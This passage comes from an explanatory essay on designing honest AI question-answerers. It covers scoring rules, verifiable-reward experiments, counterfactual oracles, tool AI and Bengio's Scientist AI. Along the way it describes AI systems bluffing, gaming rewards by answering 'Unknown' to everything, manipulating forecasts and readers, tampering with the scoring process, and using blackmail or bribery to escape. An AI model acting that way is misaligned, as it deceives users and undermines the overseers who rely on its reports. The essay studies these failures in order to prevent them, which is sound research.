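The AI uses its own concepts to work out what probably happened, the result is translated into our concepts through the correspondence c, and the ordinary meaning of the question determines the answer. For example, suppose a hacker makes a camera show a cat in an empty room. The correspondence maps the AI's description of the hacked camera to our idea of a hacked camera, whereas a human simulator concludes from the picture that there is a cat in the room.

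On this account, the real answer uses human concepts but doesn't depend on what people would believe about the cat. Part of the objection still holds, though, because there may not be a single correct way to define c. Suppose Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill. If someone asks whether she is sick, the answer under c may have to be either "sick" or "well", though neither word fits. Christiano thinks an AI would do better to describe the complication than to choose one of them.

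People's concepts can also leave out a distinction that turns out to matter. In 1763 nobody knew that the name "jade" covered two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose an oracle then knew the difference and foresaw that a lump of jadeite in a vault would turn into nephrite. If someone asked whether the jade would still be in the vault, "yes" would be correct in the language of the day, but it would leave out a change the owner might later care about a great deal. A better oracle would add that its answer leaves out a difference people had not yet learned to describe.

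Christiano originally expected such omissions to be a severe problem. He worried that an AI's plan could depend on things people have no concept of, such as tiny machines that secretly influence their decisions. He later tentatively came to think that an event we can't understand is dangerous only if it leads to something we can. If the machines bias people's brains towards a particular choice, a person might see only random-looking events in the brain. But an AI that knows what the machines will achieve can report that the events all push in one direction, without having to explain how the machines work. This reduces the problem of alien concepts, but it still depends on the AI answering honestly about the consequences.

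Suppose developers could guarantee that a reporter would only say things that are true of the predictor's internal state, given some way of attaching words to parts of that state. This guarantee wouldn't exclude the human simulator, because the reporter could choose how to attach the words. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes all of them true. A large predictor has so many internal parts that many ways of attaching words to them may make every training label true, including one that attaches "diamond" to the part that represents eggs.

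More labels and a preference for simplicity would eliminate most of the accidental interpretations, but they might not eliminate a systematic one. The reporter could predict what the evaluators would say and then interpret the words in whatever way made that answer true. If a robber hid the theft behind a screen, the reporter would say "the diamond is on its pedestal", and the sentence would be true under its own interpretation.

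The question still has a real answer, because people who ask about a diamond mean a diamond, whatever interpretation the reporter uses. But developers need some evidence besides the labels about what the predictor's internal parts represent. One suggestion is to train the reporter on the findings of researchers who study the insides of networks, so that it learns how they work out what each part represents. The researchers could also follow the predictor's concepts from the point in training where they first form, because the network is simpler then and its parts may be easier to interpret. The reporter would still copy any mistakes the researchers made, but the training would encourage it to attend to how the predictor works.

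Even with the right interpretation, many questions have more than one honest answer. A commenter on *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* pointed out that answering requires deciding what is true and then deciding which true things to mention. The second step matters little when the question is how many chairs are in a room, but a good answer to how to design a chair depends on what the person asking cares about. Hubinger would train on questions with a single right answer and hope that honesty carries over to the rest. Christiano would first get honest answers to narrow questions and then use them to judge which answer to a broad question is better, perhaps through a debate. Either way, an honest oracle needs a good model of the person it is talking to, so developers can't make it honest just by preventing it from predicting people.

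## Can answers be scored against the world instead of by people?

Developers don't always need a person to judge an answer. If a roads authority asks its oracle whether a girder will fail before the end of the year, the developers can wait until January and base the reward on whether it failed. An oracle that predicted what inspectors would say would then lose reward whenever the inspectors were wrong.

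### Scoring a stated probability

An oracle can rarely be certain whether a girder will fail, so it does better to state a probability. A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecast using the stated probability and the outcome. One common rule sets the penalty equal to the square of the error. If the oracle reports probability q that the girder will fail, its penalty is (1 − q)² if the girder fails and q² if it holds.

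Suppose the oracle believes that the probability of failure is p. Its expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is the same whatever the oracle reports, and the first is zero only when q = p. The oracle's expected loss is therefore lowest when it reports the probability it actually assigns. If p is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.16 for a report of 0.8, 0.20 for a report of 1 and 0.25 for a report of 0.5.

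A rule with this property is called strictly proper, and some reasonable-looking rules lack it. If developers penalized the same oracle by the size of its error instead of the square, it would lose 0.32 on average by reporting 0.8 and only 0.20 by reporting 1, so it would do best to exaggerate its confidence. A strictly proper rule also gives an oracle a reason to reveal how sure it is, something Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty does not require.

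Now suppose that nobody waits to see what happens to the girder. The inspectors decide instead, and they will say "it will fail" with probability h. The algebra is the same with h in place of p, so the expected loss is (q − h)² + h(1 − h), and the best report is h. For the cracked bridge, let p be 0.99 and h be 0.1:

| Oracle's report that the girder will fail | Expected loss if the girder decides | Expected loss if the inspectors decide |
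|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

The same formula rewards an honest report in the first column and a forecast of what the inspectors will say in the second. A scoring rule therefore rewards honesty only if the outcome comes from the event itself.

The rule also rewards knowledge. An oracle that knows nothing about the girder and says 50% loses 0.25, while one whose evidence justifies 99% expects to lose about 0.01. Developers want an oracle to learn more about girders, but the incentive to learn has no natural upper limit.

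### Answers that a program can check

It may take months to find out whether some answers are right. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer in seconds by comparing it with a known result or running the code on tests. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. It removes the human judge's opinion from the scoring, but its effect on honesty depends on how much the developers reward "I don't know".

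Suppose a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Saying "I don't know" then earns no more than a wrong answer, and a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth more than either. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, credit Kalai and colleagues with stating this point for language models in 2025. The remedy goes back to work by Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should decline to answer. Developers give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. If the system's confidence in its answer is t, answering is worth t − c(1 − t), which is positive only when

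t > c/(1 + c).

If a wrong answer loses 1 mark, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. Suppose an oracle faces 100 questions and has 95% confidence in 60 of its answers and 30% in the other 40. Without a penalty, its expected score is 57 marks from the first group and 12 from guessing at the rest. With a penalty of 1, those guesses would lower its expected score by 16 marks, so it does better to answer "I don't know" to those 40 questions.

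Developers could also ask the same question with different penalties for a wrong answer. If an oracle that maximizes its expected marks gives an answer when the penalty is 3 but abstains when it is 9, its confidence is between 75% and 90%.

### When only one answer can be checked

A program can often confirm one answer to a yes-or-no question but not the other. Bottman and Oblomkov consider a model that must say whether a piece of code is correct. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input on which the code fails, and running the code on that input shows whether it does. If it says "correct", no set of tests can prove it right, because the code may still fail on an untested input.

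Their reward therefore gives b for "correct" without checking, and r for "buggy" with an input that makes the program fail. On a buggy program, the model can always get b by falsely answering "correct". If a share v of its attempts to find a failing input succeed, an honest attempt earns vr on average, which is more than b only when r/b is greater than 1/v. For one of their code models v was 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

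A bridge inspection has the same structure. An inspector can confirm a crack once an oracle says where it is, but can hardly confirm that no girder is cracked. If the authority rewards every answer of "sound" that nobody refutes, its oracle can score steadily without examining the bridge.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the condition on code, on school mathematics with an option to abstain, and on a logic task in which a model says whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. In the logic task they deliberately rewarded an unproved "it follows", so that it had the same role as "correct". Across seven combinations of task and model, no run with vr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible.

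When vr/b was below 1, the result depended on whether the model could improve in time. Bottman and Oblomkov compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so that both gave the same expected reward at the start of training. With vr/b at 0.95 on the logic task, all four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs collapsed. The checker rewards only successful attempts, so the model learned to succeed more often, and v rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. That was enough to make honest attempts earn more than bluffing, on average, before bluffing had replaced them.

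Rewarding honesty much more heavily caused a different problem. After training with vr/b at 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%. In learning to call buggy programs buggy, they had also become more likely to call correct ones buggy. Similarly, an authority that paid a large bounty for cracks might get an oracle that condemned sound bridges. When the ratio was 2, neither code model ended with this bias.

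Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activity before this training. In all ten collapsed models they checked, the classifier could still rank most false conclusions below true ones. They take this as evidence that the models were bluffing. It is good evidence that the models still distinguished true conclusions from false ones internally, but weaker evidence about belief, because the classifier, with its original cutoff, now labelled between 55% and 98% of the false conclusions "it follows".

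The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and none was trained for more than 200 steps. Many of the thresholds rest on a single run, and for the code models they lie somewhere between 0.95 and 2. Bottman and Oblomkov also count a verdict as honest if it is correct, whatever the model believes. Their results support comparing vr with b before training as a warning sign, but nobody has tested this on large models or open-ended questions.

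### Learning to say "I don't know" to everything

Rewarding abstention can also go wrong. In Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics runs, a model that got about 70% of problems right kept answering under a penalty of roughly 3, but under a penalty of roughly 9 it ended up answering at most 3% of new problems. According to the formula, the best policy under the larger penalty was to keep answering the problems it was more than 90% sure of, as an ideal oracle would, but training did not find that policy.

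Liu, Dhole and colleagues found a similar collapse in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025). In one of their two sets of puzzles, a model works out the price of a restaurant dish from a chain of comparisons with other dishes. They removed a necessary comparison from half of the puzzles, so that the right answer to those was "Unknown". They trained three models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, using the same general method as Bottman and Oblomkov. This method has a model produce several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

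All three models learned to say "Unknown" every time. They scored 100% on the puzzles without an answer and 0% on the rest. Before training, each had solved less than 1% of the solvable puzzles. When every attempt in a group fails, all get the same mark, and the method has nothing to reinforce. Saying "Unknown" was right half the time, so the method could reinforce that.

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a correct worked solution to every group, so that there was always something better to compare the failed attempts with. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then got 99.3% of both kinds of puzzle right. The other two models improved less, solving 39% and 23% of the solvable puzzles while still recognising more than 90% of the unsolvable ones. Starting with easier puzzles worked even better for the largest model, but the smallest then answered "Unknown" to every puzzle.

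The method needs someone to write out the correct solution, which is easy for puzzles generated by a program but impossible for the questions people most want to ask an oracle. Liu and colleagues also define honesty as answering only when the conclusion follows from the premises. A model that misread a puzzle and sincerely gave a price that didn't follow would count as dishonest, so their scores measure whether answers are correct more than whether they match the model's beliefs.

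In both experiments, scores depended on facts that a program could check, and there was no human judge to please. Some models still settled on an answer that required no work.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts raise another difficulty, because people act on them and can change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast has no effect on the event, an assumption McCarthy stated openly in 1956. This assumption would often be false for an oracle that the public trusts.

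Suppose an oracle announces the probability q that a bank will fail this month, and that a higher announcement frightens more depositors into withdrawing their money. Let the real probability of failure after the announcement be 0.2 + 0.6q. The squared-error rule then gives these results:

| Announced probability | Real probability afterwards | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
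| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The only accurate announcement is a 0.5 probability of failure, and no other announcement scores worse. The oracle scores better by pushing the bank towards failure or survival, because that makes the outcome easier to predict. If it announces that failure is certain, its report is false and makes failure more likely, yet a rule meant to reward honesty gives it a better score than the accurate report would get.

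In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after it is made. They show that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. For questions with two possible outcomes, if a forecast can influence events only to a limited degree, scoring rules can be designed to bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as desired. They prove this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with two outcomes and audits.

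Even a fixed point may be a bad forecast to publish. If depositors believed the oracle completely, either "the bank will certainly fail" or "the bank will certainly survive" could come true if the oracle published it. Both forecasts would be honest and accurate, so an oracle scored only on accuracy would have no reason to choose the one that saved the bank.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

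Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to remove the reward for influencing readers. In their design, which they call a counterfactual oracle, a random event with a small probability decides what happens to each answer:

1. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read its answer.
2. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the outcome, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule and pays the oracle.

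The oracle must answer before it knows which will happen. Let E be the event that the answer stays hidden, F the quantity in question and o the oracle's answer. The reward is S(F, o) if E happens and 0 otherwise, so the oracle does best to set

o = 𝔼(F | E),

the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. It could frighten depositors only in the cases that pay nothing. If the bank would fail with probability 0.2 when the oracle stayed silent, the oracle says 0.2.

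Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction is public, a company makes 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast therefore makes 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicts 6, and the accurate public forecast would be 10.5. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on public predictions did not, because it kept predicting the profits companies would make without a public forecast. The experiment confirms that the design makes an oracle predict what would happen if its forecast stayed hidden. It doesn't show whether the design would restrain a capable oracle, because a network this simple could not have manipulated anyone.

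People sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody heard the oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want warnings that lead them to prevent the predicted harm. An ordinary forecaster would get a lower score if it warned that a bridge would collapse and the authority repaired it in time. A counterfactual oracle would not be penalized, because its warnings are scored only when nobody hears them.

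If the system hides one answer in a thousand from people, it will also hide about one urgent warning in a thousand while the automatic process waits to see whether the bridge falls. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the hiding happens only inside the model that the oracle plans with. People could then read every real answer, but the oracle would have to learn from some other source what happens when an answer goes unread.

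The design covers only questions that a machine can score without help. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if someone tests the treatment while the answer stays hidden and passes the result to the scoring process. The design can't easily cover whether the oracle's own plan would work, because people would have to read the plan to carry it out. It also can't cover whether a proposed way of making AI safe is sound, unless someone can specify in advance a measurement that would settle the question.

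The method can also fail if people respond to a hidden answer by putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle's best answer then depends on what they will do after hearing the second oracle's answer. One participant in a discussion of the design pointed out that this could happen by accident if several groups built such oracles for the stock market and hid their answers at different times, because each oracle would learn from a market whose traders had heard the other oracles' answers.

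Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a second design for advice that is hard to score, in which the oracle may choose only from a short list of harmless answers. Suppose a funder wants to know which of several research projects is the most promising. It can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. But the funder's judgement of the results can be entirely subjective, and in that case the oracle is again rewarded according to what an evaluator thinks.

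### Would a system that wanted accurate answers be safe?

Suppose training produced an oracle that wanted its answers to be accurate and had no interest in approval. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky disputed the common assumption that such a system would be harmless because it only answers questions. He argued that answering hard questions takes work such as choosing methods, gathering information and perhaps improving the system's own code, so an oracle with the goal of answering would adopt these as further goals.

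More information makes answers more accurate, which reduces the p(1 − p) term in the expected loss. An oracle that was 99% sure about a girder could become surer with more gauges and more computers to analyse the readings. It might then want this equipment whether or not the authority wanted it to have it.

One reply is to make the oracle want only to give the honest answer in Friedl and colleagues' sense. That answer is relative to the evidence the oracle already has, so another gauge would be no use to it. Its developers would decide how much evidence and computing power to supply. This seems a good reply, but the narrower aim also gives the oracle much less reason to look for faults in its methods.

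Yudkowsky considers a blunter remedy, in which developers forbid the oracle to affect the world except through its answers. He objects that no physical machine could meet this condition, since even a spinning hard drive exerts a very slight gravitational pull on everything around it. This objection rules out an absolute ban but is weaker against a limit on particular resources, though someone would still have to anticipate which resources mattered.

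An oracle that wanted its predictions to come true might also act on the world through its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke, citing a 2012 paper that Armstrong wrote with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, list blackmail, bribery, feigned benevolence and answers with subtle side effects among the ways an oracle might get its controllers to release it. In their basic model, at least one output lets the oracle escape, and escape brings the highest possible reward, so the oracle chooses that output. They assume this to find designs that would be safe in the worst case, so it isn't evidence that a real oracle would want to escape. But an oracle that wanted to be right about the bank would have a motive for the smaller manipulation in the table above.

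The counterfactual design addresses that motive, and a short list of allowed answers limits the oracle's ability to act on it. An oracle that can say only "yes" or "no" is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. It could still say "yes" to a forecast because saying so would make the forecast come true, so Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking it only questions whose best answer doesn't change when people hear it.

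*Dreams of Friendliness* also mentions a universe filled with "tiny users asking tiny questions". An oracle whose goal was to give as many correct answers as possible would do better with a trillion trivial questions than with one hard question about a bridge. If its goal were the highest average accuracy, it would do better with easy questions, but not necessarily many of them. If its goal were the smallest total loss under the squared-error rule, it would do best with no questions at all. Developers could easily write down one of these goals while meaning another.

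A mild form of this doesn't require superintelligence. An oracle asked whether a bridge is safe might answer the easier question of whether it will stand until tomorrow, or reply so vaguely that nothing could prove it wrong.

The usual answer to the worry about easy questions is to give the oracle a goal that covers only the current question. Armstrong and O'Rourke require this for their second design, because an oracle whose goal included later rewards might give a series of answers that were each harmless but dangerous in combination. It is uncertain whether training would produce an oracle with such a narrow goal. In a discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post by the AI safety writer Wei Dai, participants noted that common training methods improve performance within each episode, so they don't reward a system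 for sacrificing one answer to help a later one. Another participant replied that training could still find a system with longer-term goals, because such a system might be simpler.

None of these remedies makes the oracle care what people do with its answers. *Dreams of Friendliness* asks whether an oracle would think about the consequences of answering and warn the questioner if anything of value would be lost. An oracle that wanted only accuracy would have no reason to do either. A commenter on the essay imagined someone asking how to take over the world and getting an answer that worked.

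### Valuing the score

An automatic process can compare an answer only with a record of the world, such as the output of a sensor on the girder. If the sensor is stuck on "sound", the earlier formula applies as it did to the inspectors, with h as the probability that the sensor will report a failure. The report that scores best is then whatever the sensor will output. The camera in the diamond's vault has the same weakness.

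An oracle rewarded for its score might learn to value the score itself, just as one rewarded for approval might learn to value approval. Dai at first thought that a simple, isolated comparison between the oracle's answer and the recorded outcome would rule out tampering. Alex Turner objected that the comparison still runs on a physical machine, so a system that wanted a good score might try to interfere with it.

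Dai then distinguished an oracle that tries to reduce the real difference between its answer and the record from one that tries to reduce the number the machine computes. The two get the same scores in training as long as neither tampers with anything. Dai added that even the first might try to change the record to match its answer. According to Dai, developers need an oracle that reduces its real error while ignoring any influence it has on the record, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

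Dai also asked whether the risk was at least much smaller than when people judge the answers, and it probably is. A persuasive paragraph can mislead an inspector but not a program that subtracts one stored number from another. Even an oracle that valued only its score would do best by forecasting the girder accurately, as long as the sensor worked and the oracle could not reach the sensor, the stored record or the program.

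## Can a question-answerer be built with no goal at all?

A calculator multiplies 7 by 8 and displays 56 without trying to tell the truth or please anyone. If an oracle could work the same way, it would make no sense to ask whether its goal is to answer or to win approval. Developers would need to build the right calculation and make sure training added no goal to it.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early version of this view in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). His example, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise.

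Karnofsky called such systems tools and contrasted them with agents. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both kinds of system first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely intermediate outcomes and some alternatives. Suppose someone asks how to prevent human suffering, and the system finds two plans, to kill everybody or to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, but the user of a tool could read both plans and reject the first.

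Yudkowsky replied that year, and classed Karnofsky's tool as a "planning Oracle" that doesn't modify itself. Plans in general are much harder to check than driving routes. A driver mostly cares about travel time and can see if the road ends in a lake. A plan to cure a disease has far too many consequences to list, so the tool needs a standard for choosing which ones to mention. If its developers trained it to write summaries that users liked, the problem of approval would return.

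A participant in the same discussion went further and argued that any general problem-solver must have the goal of finding the action that maximises the quantity it is given. That uses the word "goal" too loosely. When a road closes, Google Maps finds another route, but it does nothing to get the road reopened. A planner could be limited in the same way and still plan very well.

Karnofsky's definitions don't cover how to get such a calculation for open-ended questions. Programmers can write a route planner by hand, but they have to train a system that answers questions about everything, and the training might give it goals.

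### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for avoiding this comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to give the probability of an answer. In standard Bayesian form, the calculation is

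Pr(answer | question, data) = Σ Pr(theory | data) × Pr(answer | question, theory),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose two theories fit a bridge's records. One has a probability of 0.7 and gives the bridge a 90% chance of failing this year. The other has a probability of 0.3 and gives it a 10% chance. The answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. No step in this calculation depends on what the questioner would like to hear. A computer that could do the sum exactly would therefore give honest answers without wanting to, which is enough to show that honest answering doesn't require a goal in principle.

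No computer can do it exactly, because there are far too many theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would approximate it. A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability of an answer. For harder questions, a second trained model, the Explainer, proposes a few statements that might help answer them. The Predictor alone estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages over several sets of statements. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose the steps of a proof, and evaluating those steps could raise the Predictor's estimate that the conjecture is true.

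### Recording who said what

Language models learn to continue human text, including its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues would rewrite the text before training, in a process they call contextualization. It turns every record into one of two kinds:

- A factual observation gives a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement.
- A communication act records that a particular source said something, with details such as the date and place of publication.

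Most text is treated as communication acts, which are records of someone making a claim. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims in its list of frequently asked questions that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record that the society made this claim is true, even though the claim is false. Whether the Earth is accelerating upward is a separate, unobserved variable. When a question involves such a record, the Explainer must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation.

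For example, suppose someone asks whether girder 12 of a bridge is cracked. The data contain reports from three inspectors that the girder is sound, along with an unusual pattern of gauge readings. Suppose the Predictor has learned the following from other bridges:

- 1% of girders have a deep crack.
- An inspector reports "sound" for 98% of sound girders and 95% of girders with a deep crack, because deep cracks are almost impossible to see.
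- The gauge pattern appears in 90% of girders with a deep crack and 0.1% of sound ones.

If these pieces of evidence are independent once the girder's condition is given, the odds that it is cracked are

(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.95 / 0.98)³ × (0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 8.3,

or a probability of about 89%. The same figures give a 95% chance that a fourth inspector would report that the girder is sound. A human simulator would answer the question about the girder with the inspector's likely verdict. The Scientist AI is meant to keep the two questions apart, so it can predict the inspectors' mistake without repeating it.

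### What ties "cracked" to cracks

The example assumes that the variable named "girder 12 is cracked" really stands for a crack. The Predictor rarely sees such facts directly, so something in training has to give the variable its meaning.

Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on compression. Suppose 100 independent sources answer the same yes-or-no question and each has a 90% chance of being right. Recording their answers separately takes 100 bits. Storing the truth takes one bit, and recording which sources got it wrong takes about 47 more on average, so a model that includes the truth needs about 48. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours models that include a hidden fact that explains what many people say.

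But the hidden variable could also represent received opinion. If all the sources learned from the same mistaken manual, a variable for what the manual says would explain their answers at least as well. Bengio and colleagues expect the wider evidence, including measurements, deductions and contradictions between sources, to rule out such readings. That seems reasonable for cracks, which affect gauges and eventually bring down bridges, but less convincing for claims that people often repeat and seldom check. Bengio and colleagues treat this expectation as an assumption that needs testing, for instance by checking whether the system's answers stay consistent when someone rewords or translates a question.

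### Training without regard to consequences

The argument that an oracle will answer only to please its evaluator assumes that its rewards follow the evaluator's judgement. The Scientist AI has no such rewards. Its Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and its training score measures how far its probabilities are from those that the data and its starting assumptions imply. Developers may not use any training signal based on the effects of its answers, or even choose between saved versions of the network by how well each performed after release. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. A user's approval is one of the effects of an answer, so it can't influence the score.

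The contextualization process still depends on people's judgement about what counts as an observation. If the process recorded inspectors' verdicts as measurements, the Predictor would learn to treat their mistakes as facts. Recording doubtful material as communication acts reduces this risk, but it can't help with a mistake that the process's designers share.

The Predictor can still forecast the effects of releasing an answer, even when the answer is a self-fulfilling prediction. Separate code uses these forecasts to decide whether to release the answer. Suppose people have specified a harm that has a 1% chance of happening if the system stays silent and a 3% chance if it answers. Answering would roughly triple the odds of the harm, and the code withholds any answer that raises the odds beyond a set limit. Someone who asked how to take over the world should therefore get no reply, though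 the Predictor itself would have no goal of stopping them.

This safeguard depends on honest forecasts of harm, so Bengio and colleagues also try to show that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that hides danger. Their theorem states that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of the training score, before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

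The argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues think R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages and wrongly approves 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a real network, a single misunderstanding of how distressed people write could cause all 10,000 errors, making R far larger.

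The theorem also doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes. A Predictor that wrongly said one girder was sound could cause a fatal accident without counting as dangerous in this sense.

### What LawZero has tested

As of late 2026, the Scientist AI is still a design. Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and they leave empirical tests to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the researchers propose experiments to test them.

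LawZero's research page presents three papers, and only one reports an experiment. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the models processed a particular sentence. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, the models could usually tell. The result is relevant to what models can report about themselves, but it doesn't test a Scientist AI.

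A full test would be expensive because the design doesn't allow the Predictor to start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning one on contextualized data could still provide some evidence about whether their approach makes answers safer and more accurate.

### Does the impossibility theorem still apply?

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. An "agent" in their proof is only a rule for answering, so removing a system's goals doesn't exempt it from the theorem. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.

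The theorem assumes that training is indifferent between systems that perform equally well. The best reply is that Bengio and colleagues require a training score with only one best solution. That solution must give the probability implied by the data and the starting assumptions for every question the system can take, including questions about things nobody has observed. In the girder example, a Predictor that put the chance of a crack at 5% would score worse than one that put it at 89%, even if nobody ever opened the girder. Developers wouldn't need to know whether it was cracked, because the 89% can be calculated from the evidence.

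If developers can construct such a score, training is no longer indifferent. But the score can't remove an ambiguity that the data leave open. Suppose two models fit the data equally well. In one, "cracked" describes the metal, and in the other it describes what inspectors would conclude. If the starting assumptions favour the first by four to one, the exact calculation keeps those odds. For a hidden crack that is 99% probable on the first reading and 10% on the second, it gives

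0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.10 ≈ 0.81.

This is much better than a confident report that the girder is sound, and it is how Bengio and colleagues want answers to reflect uncertainty about meaning. But a trained network only approximates the calculation, and it might settle on the wrong reading.

They accept that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Their accuracy standard limits unjustified confidence, such as giving a probability above 95% when the exact calculation gives less than 90%. A Predictor could meet that standard and still fail to report something it had worked out internally, because the network might represent things that it can't put into words.

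### Could a predictor acquire other goals?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a different objection in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that a network good enough to predict a physics professor's answer to a new question would need internal parts that steer its attention towards whatever is relevant. They also think that training a network to predict very well is unlikely to produce one that cares only about prediction. Turner similarly argued that a system won't necessarily come to want what its training rewards.

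Bengio and colleagues reply that training on a fixed dataset does not reward a network for steering the world, since nothing the network does can change the data. A network with the best possible score also could not use its answers to serve another goal, because the data and the starting assumptions would determine every answer. Real training stops short of that score, but they argue that the coordinated errors needed for serious harm would still be rare, whether they came from a hidden goal or from ordinary inaccuracy.

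The reply removes one reason for training to favour a goal, but a goal could still arise as a side effect of learning to predict. A network with such a goal might predict accurately on everything the developers tested and mislead them elsewhere. If training reached such networks more easily than others with the same score, C would be large and the theorem would offer little reassurance. Nobody has measured C for a Scientist AI, because nobody has built one. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. They acknowledge that this search could refute their claim that dangerous networks are rare, but couldn't prove it.

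### Choosing what to calculate

As Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness*, a system can't answer hard questions without choosing its methods. Choosing them requires finding means to an end, so this might bring goals back. In the Scientist AI, the Explainer makes many of these choices.

Such choices are harmless if they affect only the calculation. A route planner also has to choose which roads to examine first, and a poor choice just makes it slower. The danger grows when the options include actions in the world. As with the forecasts about the bank, a system could then make its question easier to answer by controlling what happens, a problem that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists. For example, it might recommend loading the bridge until it broke to make its forecast for a girder more certain.

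Bengio and colleagues would allow tool use only to reduce the error in the answer to the current question. For any trained component that chooses tools, success would have to mean a better training score, regardless of what happened in the world. The Predictor would also keep no memory between questions, which would make long plans harder to carry out.

These rules seem to forbid the loading test because it would produce new evidence instead of improving the calculation from existing evidence. But the design allows looking up an old inspection report, which also adds evidence. Developers would need a clearer line between finding information and creating it. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a tool-using Scientist AI to later work. They warn that training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressures they want to avoid.

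They expect useful systems to act, and they would put the goals that guide those actions in the code around the Predictor, where people can inspect them. A roads authority could then have a system that ordered inspections and closed lanes, while the Predictor only estimated what each step would do. Even if the Predictor had no goals, the whole system would have whatever goals its programmers wrote into the code.

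## What do current models do when truth and approval come apart?

Nobody has built a Scientist AI. People today consult language models that learned to answer from human judgements, and researchers have tested what these models do when a false answer would please people more than a true one. A model that gives the false answer may want approval, or may have learned to predict what its evaluators think. It could also be ignorant of the truth, repeating something people often write, or playing a role someone gave it. An experiment provides evidence about a model's aims only if it rules out some of these explanations.

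### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

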